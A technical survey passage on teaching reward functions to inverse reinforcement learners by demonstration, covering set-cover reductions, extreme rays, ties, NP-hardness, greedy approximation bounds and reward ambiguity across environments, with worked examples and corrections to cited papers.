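Brown and Niekum go through the list once and delete each redundant constraint as soon as they find it. If a program instead tested every constraint against the full list, it would delete both copies of a duplicated constraint, because each copy makes the other redundant. Avis and Jordan (2024), in *Parallel Redundancy Removal in lrslib with Application to Projections*, had to deal with this problem when they split the tests among many processors. Duplicates can also be hard to spot. In one of their examples, two inequalities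 look different, but an equation elsewhere in the system makes them equivalent, so either one can be removed, but not both.

A pass through the list takes one linear program per constraint, or at most 243 small programs for a nine-by-nine grid with four actions. Fukuda and Szedlák (2016), in *Redundancies in Linear Systems with two Variables per Inequality*, describe a faster method due to Clarkson. It solves the same number of programs, but each contains only constraints already known to be necessary, which saves a lot of work when most of the list is redundant.

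### Why a teacher has to cover every extreme ray

A cover of the universe is sufficient to identify the class, but that alone doesn't show that a smaller set of demonstrations couldn't do it too. Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*, proved that every element must be covered, for a simpler learner. Their learner has no reward function and does no planning. It gives each action in each state a score w·φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) lists known features of the action in that state, and takes the action with the highest score. If the teacher demonstrates action a in state s, the learner concludes that

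w·( φ(s, a) − φ(s, b) ) > 0 for every other action b

These constraints have the same form as those on rewards, with features in place of discounted feature counts. The main difference is that the inequalities are strict, which excludes the edges of the cone.

Bharti and colleagues' proof works with the difference vectors instead of the weights. Adding up non-negative multiples of the difference vectors generates a second cone, and a constraint is redundant exactly when its vector lies in the cone that the others generate. In the six-cell grid, for example,

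(1, −1) = (2.539, −1) + 1.539·(−1, 0)

so the constraint w₀ ≥ w₁ follows from the other two. An extreme ray is a direction at the edge of this cone that cannot be built from other directions in it. More precisely, whenever two vectors in the cone add up to a vector on the ray, both must lie on the ray themselves. The grid's cone has two extreme rays, (−1, 0) and (2.539, −1), one for each non-redundant constraint.

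In their first lemma, Bharti and colleagues show that a subset of the difference vectors generates the whole cone, and leaves the same weights possible, if and only if it includes at least one vector on each extreme ray. In the second, they conclude that a set of demonstrations teaches the policy exactly when it covers every extreme ray.

The "if" part holds because every vector in the cone is a sum of non-negative multiples of vectors on the extreme rays, so their constraints imply all the rest. For the "only if" part, suppose that no demonstration supplies a vector on one of the rays, and let r be a difference vector on it. Since the ray is extreme, r is not such a sum of the vectors that the demonstrations do supply. By linear programming duality, some weight vector w then satisfies all the constraints from the demonstrations but has w·r < 0. The learner cannot rule out w, but with these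 weights it would prefer a wrong action in the state that r comes from. In the grid, if no demonstration supplies the ray (2.539, −1), the weights −1 and −2 satisfy every other constraint, but an agent with those weights cuts through the grey cell.

The argument doesn't depend on where the difference vectors come from, so it also applies to rewards. If a teacher fails to cover a ray, the learner's cone contains weights for which the teacher's policy is not optimal. If the teacher's action is the only optimal one in each state, a learner that adopts these weights will take a suboptimal action in some state. Its policy loss is then positive if every state can be a starting state.

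The argument so far assumes that the learner might settle on any weights consistent with the demonstrations. A learner with its own rule for choosing among those weights may need fewer demonstrations. After the trajectory along the bottom row of the grid, the possible weights form a 45-degree wedge, and the class takes up 21.5 of those degrees. A learner that picks a direction at random from the wedge has about a 48% chance of behaving perfectly, even though the teacher has left a ray uncovered. Brown and Niekum call exact teaching an instance of set cover, but they name particular learning algorithms as the learner. For any one of those algorithms, the smallest cover can be larger than the smallest set of demonstrations that happens to work.

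A teacher never needs more demonstrations than the cone has extreme rays, since one per ray is always enough. With two features and no ties, the cone is a wedge with at most two extreme rays, so two demonstrations suffice however large the environment is. With three features, the number of extreme rays has no fixed limit. *On the Cardinality of Positively Linearly Independent Sets* (Hare and Song, 2015) shows this by placing any number of points (x, y) on a circle and turning each into the vector (x, y, 1). No point on a circle is a weighted average of other points on it, so no vector is a nonnegative combination of the others, and each lies on a different extreme ray.

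### The diamond game

Bharti and colleagues illustrate their result with a game in which two features make a large state space easy to teach. A board has six slots in a row, each empty or holding one of four kinds of diamond, which differ in their number of edges. The board is never completely empty, so there are 5⁶ − 1 = 15,624 boards. The rule is to pick the diamond with the most edges, or the rightmost of these if several tie. The learner scores each slot by two features, its position (1 to 6) and the number of edges on its diamond (0 if the slot is empty).

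Suppose the rule picks slot a, and let b be any other slot. The difference vector is

( a − b, edges in a − edges in b )

If the two slots have equally many edges, b must be to the left of a, since the rule picks the rightmost. The vector is then a positive multiple of (1, 0). If slot a has more edges, the second number is at least 1, and the first is at least −5, because the two slots are at most five places apart. Any such vector (x, y) can be written as

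(x, y) = y·(−5, 1) + (x + 5y)·(1, 0)

Both multipliers are non-negative because x ≥ −5 and y ≥ 1. The rays (−5, 1) and (1, 0) therefore generate every difference vector from the 15,624 boards, and they are the cone's two extreme rays.

Two boards are enough to cover them. On the first, slot 1 holds a square and slot 6 a triangle, and the teacher picks the square. Subtracting the triangle's features from the square's gives (1 − 6, 4 − 3) = (−5, 1). On the second, slots 1 and 2 both hold triangles and the teacher picks slot 2, which gives (1, 0). The learner concludes that the position weight is positive and that the edge weight is more than five times as large. With such weights, an extra edge always outweighs position, and position decides between shapes with the same number of edges.

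One board is not enough, because no single board can give vectors on both the ray (−5, 1) and the ray (1, 0). A vector lies on the ray (−5, 1) only if x + 5y = 0, which requires x = −5 and y = 1, so the teacher must have picked a diamond in slot 1 over one in slot 6 with one edge fewer. The ray (1, 0) requires a diamond with the same number of edges to the left of the one picked, and nothing is to the left of slot 1. The minimum is therefore exactly two boards.

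Each board alone leaves a different mistake possible. After only the first board, the learner could hold a position weight of −1 and an edge weight of 1, and would then pick the leftmost of several equal diamonds. After only the second board, it could hold a position weight of 1 and an edge weight of 2. On the first board, it would then score the square at 1 + 8 = 9 and the triangle at 6 + 6 = 12, and pick the triangle.

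A teacher who chose boards at random would usually take much longer. If the diamonds have three, four, five and six edges, 7,824 boards, about half of the total, cover the ray (1, 0), but only 353 cover (−5, 1). The teacher would need about 44 random boards on average to find one that covers (−5, 1).

### What ties do to the reduction

Bharti and colleagues' lemmas do not apply when actions tie, because they require a weight vector for which every demonstrated action is strictly the best. Brown and Niekum do allow ties and present this as an advantage of SCOT over the volume method. When there are ties, a cover still identifies the class, but even the smallest cover may use more demonstrations than necessary. Brown and Niekum do not mention this problem, but one can derive it from a small example.

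An agent starts at one of three junctions. The first leads to ending A or B, the second to B or C, and the third to C or A. Each ending has its own feature, and nothing else carries reward. The three endings are worth the same to the teacher, so it tosses a coin at every junction. A demonstration is a single choice at one junction. Choosing A over B shows that w(A) ≥ w(B), where w(A) is the reward weight on A's feature, and choosing B over A shows the reverse. The six possible demonstrations give six constraints, which together imply that all three weights are equal.

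Because every difference vector comes with its opposite, the cone they generate contains whole lines. In this example it is a plane, and a plane has no extreme rays to cover. It also has no unique minimal description. These three constraints are enough to make the weights equal, and none of them is redundant:

w(A) ≥ w(B), w(B) ≥ w(C), w(C) ≥ w(A)

So are these four:

w(A) ≥ w(B), w(B) ≥ w(A), w(B) ≥ w(C), w(C) ≥ w(B)

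The constraints SCOT keeps depend on the order in which it tests them. If it starts with the two that compare C with A, it deletes both as redundant and keeps the other four, which are then all necessary. If it starts with w(B) ≥ w(A), w(C) ≥ w(B) and w(A) ≥ w(C), it deletes those and keeps the other three. Each demonstration reveals only one constraint, so the teacher needs four demonstrations in the first case and three in the second.

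The two lists correspond to a standard example in geometry. In *The geometry and classification of positive frames*, Mondal, Han and colleagues (2026) give a set of three vectors and a set of four that each generate the plane and are minimal, meaning that no vector can be dropped. They also cite Davis's theorem that a minimal generating set for a space of n dimensions has between n + 1 and 2n vectors. *Exact Risk Ratios for Weighted Data Selection in Linear Regression* (2026) recounts that the largest sets consist of opposite pairs, which a teacher produces by demonstrating both sides of a tie. With eleven equally good endings and a junction for every pair, SCOT could select 20 demonstrations when 11 would be enough.

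According to Avis and Jordan, this can't happen if the region that the constraints define has an interior, because its minimal description is then unique up to scaling. Fukuda and Szedlák explain that without an interior, redundancies depend on one another, so deleting one constraint can make another necessary. All six constraints in the example are redundant at first, but at most three can be deleted. Ties between actions with identical feature counts don't cause this, because SCOT discards their constraints.

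The teaching problem is still a set cover problem when there are ties, but the elements have to be different. Bharti and colleagues first define the universe as all the weight vectors outside the class, and each demonstration covers the ones it rules out. This universe is infinite, so they replace it with extreme rays. The infinite version remains exact with ties if it is adapted to constraints that allow equality.

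In the example with three endings, only the order of the weights matters, and three weights have 13 possible orders, counting ties. The order in which all weights are equal is the class, so the demonstrations must rule out the other 12. Choosing A over B rules out the five orders in which w(A) is smaller than w(B), and each of the other demonstrations also rules out five. Two demonstrations can therefore rule out at most ten, so the minimum is three. This method soon becomes impractical as the number of endings grows. Ten endings have over 100 million orders, compared with 90 constraints.

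The example also shows that a teacher may not need to identify the class. The three endings are worth the same, so the learner's policy loss is zero whichever it chooses, even without demonstrations. SCOT would still use three or four demonstrations to teach that the weights are equal.

A teacher that breaks ties consistently would partly avoid this problem. If it always prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, the class has an interior and two extreme rays, and two demonstrations identify it. But if its preferences are circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, its choices again imply that all three weights are equal, although it never demonstrates both sides of any tie.

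## How hard the minimum is to find, and how close greedy selection comes

Once teaching is written as a set cover problem, the teacher can use any method for finding small covers to choose demonstrations. This does not show that teaching is hard, because easy problems can also be written as set cover. With two features and no ties, for example, a teacher never needs more than two demonstrations and can find the smallest set by trying every pair. Proving that teaching is hard requires turning every set cover problem into a teaching problem.

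### Turning set cover into teaching

Finding a smallest cover is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the size of its input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms can solve, and NP is the class of those whose yes answers they can check. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, and if they are right, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a smallest cover.

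Bharti and colleagues proved that finding a smallest teaching set is NP-hard too, for their learner that scores actions directly and has no reward function. From any set cover problem, they build a teaching problem with one state for each subset and one direction for each element. With N elements, element i becomes the vector

ψᵢ = ( cos(2πi/N), sin(2πi/N), 10 )

The N vectors point to different places on a circle, so each lies on its own extreme ray. The correct action is the same in every state. Each state also has one wrong action for each element i of its subset, and subtracting that action's features from the correct action's gives ψᵢ. States with small subsets repeat a vector so that all states have the same number of actions. With weights (0, 0, 1), the correct action scores 10 points more than any wrong one, so the learner can represent the policy.

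A set of demonstrations teaches this policy exactly when it covers all the rays, which happens exactly when the corresponding subsets cover the universe. The smallest teaching set therefore has as many demonstrations as the smallest cover has subsets, so a fast algorithm for finding the smallest teaching set would also solve set cover quickly.

The printed formula divides by the number of subsets instead of the number of elements, so the proof fails for some problems. For example, if the subsets are {1, 2} and {3}, dividing by 2 gives elements 1 and 3 the same direction. One demonstration would then teach the policy, even though a cover needs both subsets. The proof works if there are as many directions as elements.

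### Hardness for learners that infer rewards

Bharti and colleagues' theorem is not stated in terms of rewards, but one can derive the same result for rewards from an environment with one decision per trip. The agent starts at one of several junctions, one for each subset. From there it can go to the good ending or to the bad ending for any element of that junction's subset. Each ending has its own feature, and the junctions have none. The teacher values the good ending at 1 and the bad ones at 0.

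A demonstration is a trip from one junction to the good ending. It shows that w(good) ≥ w(bad i) for every element i in the junction's subset. None of these inequalities follows from the others, because raising one bad ending's weight above the good ending's violates only that bad ending's inequality. The universe therefore has one constraint per element, and the demonstrations identify the reward equivalence class exactly when their subsets form a cover. If the constraint for element i is missing, the learner may prefer bad ending i and lose return wherever that ending is available.

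This environment uses one feature per ending, but three in total are enough. If the good ending has features (0, 0, 0) and bad ending i has features −ψᵢ, comparing the two gives w·ψᵢ ≥ 0, as in Bharti and colleagues' construction. Finding the fewest demonstrations that identify the class is therefore NP-hard even with three features.

### What greedy selection guarantees

Brown and Niekum state that SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the minimum number of demonstrations. Since 1 − 1/e is about 0.63, this would literally mean that SCOT can use fewer demonstrations than the minimum. The factor applies to a different problem, in which the teacher tries to cover as many constraints as possible with a fixed number of demonstrations.

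Picking k demonstrations greedily covers at least 63% as many constraints as the best k demonstrations do. To prove this, suppose the best k cover C constraints and greedy selection has covered c so far. The best k include at least C − c constraints that greedy selection has missed, so one of the k must cover at least (C − c)/k of them. The next greedy pick adds at least that many. Each pick therefore reduces the shortfall C − c to at most 1 − 1/k of its previous size. After k picks, the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ·C, which is less than C/e, or about 37% of C.

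If k is the size of the smallest cover, C is the whole universe. Greedy selection has then covered at least 63% of the constraints by the time an ideal teacher would have finished. The number of further picks it needs depends on m, the largest number of constraints in the universe that any one demonstration covers. The total is at most H(m) times the minimum, where

H(m) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

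Chvátal proved this for set cover in 1979. Wolsey's 1982 paper, which Brown and Niekum cite for their factor, extends it to a wider class of covering problems.

The proof divides each pick equally among the constraints it newly covers. If a pick covers r new constraints, each gets a share of 1/r, so all the shares add up to the number of picks. For any demonstration in the smallest cover, the shares of its constraints can be bounded in reverse order, starting with the constraint that greedy selection covered last. Just before greedy selection covered that constraint, this demonstration would have added at least one new constraint. Greedy selection always picks the demonstration that adds the most, so its actual pick also added at least one, and the share is at most 1. Just before it covered the second to last, this demonstration would have added at least two, so that share is at most 1/2,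 and so on. The shares for one demonstration therefore add up to at most H(m). Since the demonstrations in the smallest cover together account for every constraint, greedy selection makes at most H(m) times as many picks as there are demonstrations in that cover.

In a state with |A| actions, a single state-action pair reveals at most |A| − 1 constraints. Bharti and colleagues give log(|A| − 1) as the factor for their greedy algorithm, where the correct bound is H(|A| − 1):

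| Demonstration | Most constraints revealed, m | H(m) | ln m |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, two actions | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One pair, three actions | 2 | 1.5 | 0.69 |
| One pair, four actions | 3 | 1.83 | 1.10 |
| One pair, five actions | 4 | 2.08 | 1.39 |
| Trajectory of 20 steps, four actions | 60 | 4.68 | 4.09 |

For two actions, greedy selection finds the minimum, because no demonstration covers more than one constraint. The printed factor would wrongly imply that the teacher needs no demonstrations.

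The bound also limits how small the minimum can be. In Brown and Niekum's nine-by-nine grids with four actions, SCOT selected 17.2 pairs on average, so the smallest covers must have averaged at least 17.2/1.83 ≈ 9.4 pairs. Longer demonstrations weaken the bound because they increase m, but m can never exceed the number of non-redundant constraints.

Brown and Niekum mention that some demonstrations may be more expensive or dangerous than others. Chvátal's theorem still applies if each demonstration has a weight that reflects this. Greedy selection then takes the demonstration with the lowest weight per new constraint, and its total weight is at most H(m) times the lowest possible. The theorem covers only one set cover problem at a time, whereas Larian and colleagues' algorithm chooses environments first and then feedback within them. The smallest set of feedback within the chosen environments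 can be larger than the smallest set overall.

### Where greedy selection goes wrong

Six constraints are enough for greedy selection to miss the minimum. Let three demonstrations cover

- X = {1, 2, 4, 5}
- Y = {1, 2, 3}
- Z = {4, 5, 6}

Greedy selection takes X first because X covers the most constraints. Covering the remaining constraints, 3 and 6, requires both Y and Z, so greedy selection ends up with three demonstrations when Y and Z alone would have been enough.

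This is also a counterexample to the factor that Bharti and colleagues printed, if the logarithm is natural. X needs five actions, so their factor is ln 4 ≈ 1.39, which would allow at most 2.77 demonstrations.

Here the teacher could repair the result by checking afterwards for unnecessary demonstrations and dropping X. That doesn't help if the greedy picks don't overlap. For example, 30 constraints could form two rows of 15, with one demonstration covering each row. Four other demonstrations cover the first eight columns, the next four, the next two and the last one. Greedy selection takes the first eight columns, because they contain 16 constraints and a row has only 15. Each row then has seven constraints left, but the next four columns contain eight, so greedy selection takes those, and it continues in the same way until every constraint is covered. It uses four demonstrations where two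 suffice, and dropping any of the four would leave some constraints uncovered.

Greedy selection can use five demonstrations with 31 columns, and six with 63, when two are enough in both cases. As the number of columns grows, it can exceed the minimum by any factor. This rules out another reading of Brown and Niekum's claim, that SCOT uses at most 1/0.63 ≈ 1.58 times the minimum number of demonstrations.

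Bharti and colleagues compared greedy selection with a known minimum in a family of problems called the polygon tower. Its states are numbered 2 to n, and state s covers s rays spaced evenly around a circle. A state therefore covers all the rays of any state whose number divides its own, and the smallest teaching set consists of the states above n/2. For n = 44, that is 22 of the 43 states. Greedy selection found the minimum for all 12 values of n they tried, from 3 to 44, but it could not have failed. Any state at or below n/2 adds fewer new rays than the state with twice its number, or none at all, so greedy selection never takes it. The experiment is therefore little evidence of how greedy selection performs on harder problems.

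### Volume, coverage and performance

Cakmak and Lopes proved a 63% guarantee for their method of choosing demonstrations to shrink the volume of possible weights. Each demonstration removes a region of weight space, and several remove the union of their regions, so the proof for a fixed number of demonstrations still holds when volumes replace numbers of constraints.

Their theorem has a problem with signs. They score a set of demonstrations by G, which is minus the fraction of the cube that is still possible, and state that

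G(greedy) ≥ (1 − 1/e)·G(best)

The inequality makes sense only for the volume removed. If it applied to the volume left, greedy selection would have to leave at most 3.2% of the cube when the best set leaves 5%, and so do better than the best set. If the best set removes 95%, greedy selection with the same number of demonstrations removes at least 60%, so it may leave 40% where the best set leaves 5%. The proof is a sketch for teachers with deterministic policies, and it assumes that the algorithm can measure volumes accurately.

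Covering 63% of the constraints does not guarantee 63% of the teacher's performance either. Suppose the three demonstrations X, Y and Z are trips from junctions to the good ending, which is worth 1, while bad ending 6 is worth −100 and the other bad endings 0. A teacher who stops after X and Y has covered five of the six constraints, but the learner may still prefer ending 6 and will then go there whenever it starts at junction Z. At γ = 0.9, its return from Z is then 0.9·(1 + 100) = 90.9 lower than the teacher's. If the learner is equally likely to start at each of the three junctions, its policy loss is 30.3, compared with a return of 0.9 for the teacher.

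In the six-cell grid, by contrast, covering half the constraints can be nearly enough. The trajectory along the bottom row covers only one of the two constraints in the universe, but it also reveals the redundant constraint w₀ ≥ w₁. Unless its weights lie on an edge of the remaining wedge, the learner can go wrong only from the top right corner. With true weights of −1 and −4, its policy loss is at most 0.26.

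A count of constraints doesn't reflect how much loss a mistake would cause, or which rewards the redundant constraints rule out before the cover is complete. A teacher who can't show enough demonstrations for a full cover could weight each constraint by the loss that missing it might cause. Greedy selection would still get at least 63% of the greatest total weight possible with that many demonstrations, but the loss from missing several constraints may not equal the sum of their weights.

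### Limits on any fast algorithm

A cleverer algorithm can't improve much on greedy selection in general. Since m is at most the number of constraints n, the greedy factor H(m) is at most 1 + ln n. *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* (Dinur and Steurer, 2013) proved that approximating set cover to within a factor of (1 − ε)·ln n is NP-hard for every ε > 0. This limit also applies to choosing demonstrations, because the junction environment has one constraint per element and the same minimum as the original set cover problem.

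Proofs of this kind translate a logical formula into a set cover problem. If some assignment of true and false values satisfies the formula, the problem has a cover of a known size K. If none does, every cover needs close to K·ln n sets. An algorithm with a better factor than ln n would return a noticeably smaller cover in the first case than is possible in the second, so the size of its cover would show whether the formula is satisfiable, which is NP-hard to decide.

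Melder (2021), in *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results*, traces how the assumptions behind this result became weaker. Feige reached the ln n threshold in 1998, but the proof turns a formula of size N into a set cover problem with roughly N^(log log N) elements, which takes slightly more than polynomial time to write down. Feige therefore had to assume that some problems in NP cannot be solved in time N^O(log log N), a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Moshkovitz later derived the threshold from P ≠ NP and an additional conjecture. Dinur and Steurer then proved the part of that conjecture the argument needs, so their limit requires only P ≠ NP.

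It is therefore unaffected by the October 2026 refutation of a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT with N variables takes time at least 2^(cN), for some fixed c > 0. 3-SAT is the problem of satisfying a formula whose clauses have three variables each. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the running time of an algorithm from OpenAI has an exponent of order N·log log N/√(log N), which grows more slowly than N. Anthropic's *A 2^o(N) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with its own algorithm.

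The new algorithms do not refute Feige's assumption either. They are still far slower than N^O(log log N), and Computational Complexity points out that they do not speed up every problem in NP.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does remove an argument that finding the smallest teaching set takes time exponential in the number of candidate demonstrations, at least in the worst case. The hypothesis implied that finding the largest clique in a network of N points (the largest group in which every two points are linked) takes time exponential in N. This can be restated as a teaching problem with one demonstration per point and one constraint per missing link, where each constraint is revealed by either of the two points that lack the link. The points outside a clique always cover all the constraints, so the largest clique corresponds to the smallest teaching set.

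The new algorithm makes no practical difference yet. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### When few demonstrations reveal each constraint

If at most f candidate demonstrations reveal each constraint, the teacher can use a different algorithm. It picks any uncovered constraint, adds all the demonstrations that reveal it, and repeats until every constraint is covered. Every cover must include at least one of the demonstrations added in each round, and no demonstration is added twice, so the result is at most f times the minimum. If f = 1, the algorithm is exact, because only one demonstration reveals each constraint and the teacher must show it.

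With f = 2, the problem is the same as vertex cover, which asks for the fewest points in a network such that every link has a chosen point on at least one end. Here the points are demonstrations and the links are constraints. For larger f, each link joins f points instead of two. *A New Multilayered PCP and the Hardness of Hypergraph Vertex Cover* proved that for f ≥ 3 it is NP-hard to guarantee a factor below f − 1. The simple algorithm guarantees a factor of f, so a fast algorithm might still have guaranteed something in between, such as 2.5 for f = 3.

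Closing the gap required Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. It concerns puzzles in which each condition links two variables, and the value of either determines the value the other must have. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the conditions can hold together from puzzles in which hardly any can. *Approximate Hypergraph Vertex Cover and generalized Tuza's conjecture* (2020) notes that the conjecture raises the limit from f − 1 to f.

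One of OpenAI's models found a proof of the conjecture, which OpenAI released in October 2026. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof came with a certificate for the proof checker Lean. The stronger limit, that no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor below f, now follows from P ≠ NP alone. For f = 2, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also lists a proof, independent of the conjecture, that guaranteeing any factor below 2 is NP-hard.

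These limits apply when there is no fixed cap on how many constraints a demonstration may reveal. A single pair with four actions reveals at most three, so greedy selection's factor of 1.83 for such pairs is consistent with the limits, even when f = 2. With 20-step trajectories, greedy selection's bound rises to 4.68, and the simple algorithm has the better guarantee if each constraint appears in at most four trajectories. A teacher can run both algorithms and keep the smaller set.

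## What demonstrations in one environment cannot settle

A full cover of the constraints gives a learner the whole reward equivalence class of one environment, but the learner may have to act in another. Suppose that walls in the six-cell grid lengthen the detour around the grey cell while the direct route stays the same. With a white weight of −1 and γ = 0.9, the grey weight at which an agent switches routes depends on the length of the detour:

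| White cells on the detour | Grey weight below which an agent goes around | What a teacher with weights −1 and −4 does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (the original grid) | −2.54 | Goes around |
| 7 | −3.79 | Goes around |
| 9 | −4.80 | Cuts through the grey cell |

A learner that inferred a grey weight of −3 from the original grid would cut through the grey cell when the detour has seven cells, and lose 0.19. A learner that inferred −400 would go around when the detour has nine cells, and lose 0.72. No further demonstration in the original grid could prevent either mistake, but demonstrations in all three grids would narrow the grey weight to between −4.80 and −3.79.

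### Directions that an environment never exposes

Larian and colleagues proved that unlimited feedback of any kind from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. Their theorem concerns a teaching environment and a new environment with the same features and the same true weights w\*. An environment's span is the set of all weighted sums of the differences between the discounted feature counts of pairs of possible trajectories. If the new environment's span contains a direction that the teaching environment's span lacks, some weight vector fits all feedback from the teaching environment but contradicts feedback from the new one.

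The proof constructs such a weight vector by perturbing w\*. Take a vector that lies in the new environment's span but not in the teaching environment's, and remove the part of it that the teaching environment's span does contain. The remainder, u, is perpendicular to every difference vector d in the teaching environment, so

(w\* + εu)·d = w\*·d

The weights w\* + εu therefore rank all trajectories in the teaching environment exactly as w\* does, however large ε is. In the new environment, at least one pair of trajectories has a difference vector d′ (the better minus the worse) that is not perpendicular to u. Choose the sign of u so that u·d′ < 0, and let

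ε > w\*·d′ / |u·d′|

Then (w\* + εu)·d′ is negative, and the perturbed weights rank this pair the wrong way round.

For example, let red be a third feature with a true weight of −2. The six-cell grid has no red cells, so u points in the red direction. In a new grid, the bottom middle cell is red. The detour has a return of −4.91, against −5.41 for the direct route, and its red count is 0.81. Lowering the red weight by more than 0.50/0.81 ≈ 0.62 makes the direct route score higher. A learner taught only in the original grid has no evidence about red, so it could easily infer a weight of −3 and wrongly take the direct route.

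The theorem guarantees a wrongly ranked pair of trajectories, but not a policy loss. Suppose the new environment consists of a white island and a red island with no way to cross between them. How a stay on one ranks against a stay on the other depends on the red weight, but an agent never gets to choose between the islands, so a wrong red weight doesn't reduce the reward it earns.

### Layouts that expose every direction

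Larian and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two small grids of white and grey cells that have the same reward but different layouts. The class of one layout lies strictly inside the class of the other, so a learner taught in the layout with the smaller class has a reward that fits both. A learner taught only in the layout with the larger class may fail when it moves to the other.

With two features, however, the theorem applies only if all difference vectors in the teaching layout lie on one line, and few such grids meet that condition. At γ = 0.9, the white and grey counts of a trajectory that never ends add up to 10. If the agent can spend time on both colours, two endless trajectories with different mixtures differ in the direction (1, −1). The counts of a trajectory that reaches the exit add up to less than 10, so its difference from an endless one points in another direction. These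 two directions span the plane, so no direction u is perpendicular to both. The exception is a layout in which all cells but the exit have the same colour.

Unless one of the two layouts is of that kind, they show the same weaker ambiguity as the grids with longer detours. In those grids, the class for the seven-cell detour lies inside the class for the five-cell detour, although both grids expose every direction. The ambiguity remains because the demonstrations don't place the boundaries tightly enough.

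Larian and colleagues also sampled 200 two-by-three layouts with one to five grey cells. The regions left by demonstrations ranged from thin wedges to much larger areas. They say this confirms that the ambiguity in the theorem is typical, but only layouts with a single colour outside the exit can meet the theorem's condition. The sample still shows that layout matters for a teacher who gives only demonstrations.

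### Comparisons, corrections and stops

A teacher can narrow this weaker ambiguity without leaving the environment by ranking trajectories that it would never demonstrate. Consider two poor trips from the top right corner of the six-cell grid. One cuts through the grey cell and has a return of −5.41. The other bumps into the wall twice before taking the detour and has a return of −5.22. If the teacher prefers the second trip, the grey weight must be below −3.79, the same bound that a demonstration with the seven-cell detour would give. With three bumps, the second trip's return falls to −5.70, so the teacher prefers the trip through the grey cell, which means the grey weight must be above −4.32.

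Unlimited comparisons would fix the grey weight at exactly −4. An agent that starts in the corner can choose white or grey at every step, so an endless trip can have any grey count from 0 to 9. At a weight of −4, an endless trip with a grey count of about 0.47 ties exactly with a trip that spends three steps on the grey cell and then leaves. Comparing that shorter trip with endless trips whose grey counts are slightly higher or lower narrows the possible weights toward −4 from both sides.

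Larian and colleagues state as a general proposition that unlimited comparisons leave a strictly smaller region of possible weights than unlimited demonstrations. A demonstration shows that an optimal trajectory is at least as good as any other from the same start. Comparisons can show this too, and they can also rank two suboptimal trajectories or trajectories from different starts.

The proposition needs a non-redundancy assumption to show that the region is strictly smaller, which Larian and colleagues give in their appendix. At least one of the teacher's rankings must not follow from the demonstrations, and it must rule out a positive volume of the weights that fit them. A single junction with two endings fails the assumption, because a demonstration already ranks the only two trajectories. With three endings, the demonstration shows that the best ending beats the other two, and a comparison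 can add which of those two is better.

Ties are a further problem because the formal definition counts only comparisons in which one trajectory is strictly better. If two endings tie for best and the teacher demonstrates both, the learner infers that their weights are equal. It could not infer this from strict comparisons with a third ending. The proposition therefore also requires that no such ties exist or that the teacher can report them.

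Narrowing the set of weight vectors further matters only for transfer to other environments. At the junction with three endings, the teacher's choice is already optimal under every weight vector consistent with the demonstration, so the agent doesn't need to know how the other two endings rank. It needs that ranking at another junction that offers only those two.

A correction replaces the learner's trajectory with a better one from the same start state. According to a second proposition by Larian and colleagues, unlimited comparisons also narrow the region more than unlimited corrections. This requires at least two start states and a ranking of trajectories from different start states that the corrections do not imply. The six-cell grid does not meet this requirement, because the trips that fix the grey weight at −4 all start in the top right corner, so corrections could fix that weight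 too.

An emergency stop shows that halting is better than carrying on. It involves only the features that the agent meets on that one trajectory, and Larian and colleagues proved that comparisons are again more informative under the same kind of assumption. What can be learned from a stop also depends on how long the halted agent is assumed to stand still. In their main text, it stands still for the rest of the original trajectory. A teacher would then stop an agent in the top right corner that is about to cut through the grey cell, because the penalty is 2.71 for standing still and 5.41 for cutting through. In the appendix's formula, the agent stands still forever, for a penalty of 10, so the teacher would let it continue.

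Demonstrations do better when feedback is limited. The trajectory from the top right corner gives 12 constraints, three of them distinct, while a comparison gives only one. Larian and colleagues drew between one and 20 pieces of feedback at random in a layout with two features, and measured how much of the weight space remained. On average over 100 draws, demonstrations left the least weight space however many pieces were drawn. Comparisons came close only with about 15 pieces or more, and corrections and stops levelled off with much more of the space remaining.

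Drawing pairs at random puts comparisons at a disadvantage, since most random pairs are uninformative. A teacher who chooses the pairs needs only two comparisons to identify the class in the six-cell grid. One compares the detour with the direct route, and the other compares the detour with the same detour after one bump.

### Learning a reward over several environments

A learner that can choose the environments in which it watches the demonstrator can remove much more of the ambiguity. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes ambiguity that no environment can resolve from ambiguity that another environment might. If the reward depends only on the state and agents act forever, only the reward's scale and an added constant stay hidden in every environment, except that the all-zero reward also always remains possible.

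Experiments can settle everything else. In one of Amin and Singh's mazes, an agent always takes the shortest path to a location x. It may value only x, or it may also value another location y, but less. In a second maze, y is four steps away and x is eleven. If the agent goes to y there, and nothing else carries reward, then y is worth at least γ⁷ times as much as x, or about 48% as much for a discount factor γ of 0.9.

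If the learner can set the transitions freely, it can find the reward of every state. It first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair, which shows which of the two has the higher reward. Repeating this with the winners finds the best state, and a similar tournament finds the worst. In every other state, the learner then has the agent choose between staying forever and a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and otherwise to the worst. It adjusts each state's probability by binary search until the agent is nearly indifferent.

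The number of environments grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the precision, because one environment tests all the states at once. For 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, the search needs about 27 environments: about 10 for each of the two tournaments and seven for the gambles. But the learner sees the agent's whole policy in each environment, which amounts to about 27,000 demonstrations if each state-action pair counts as one.

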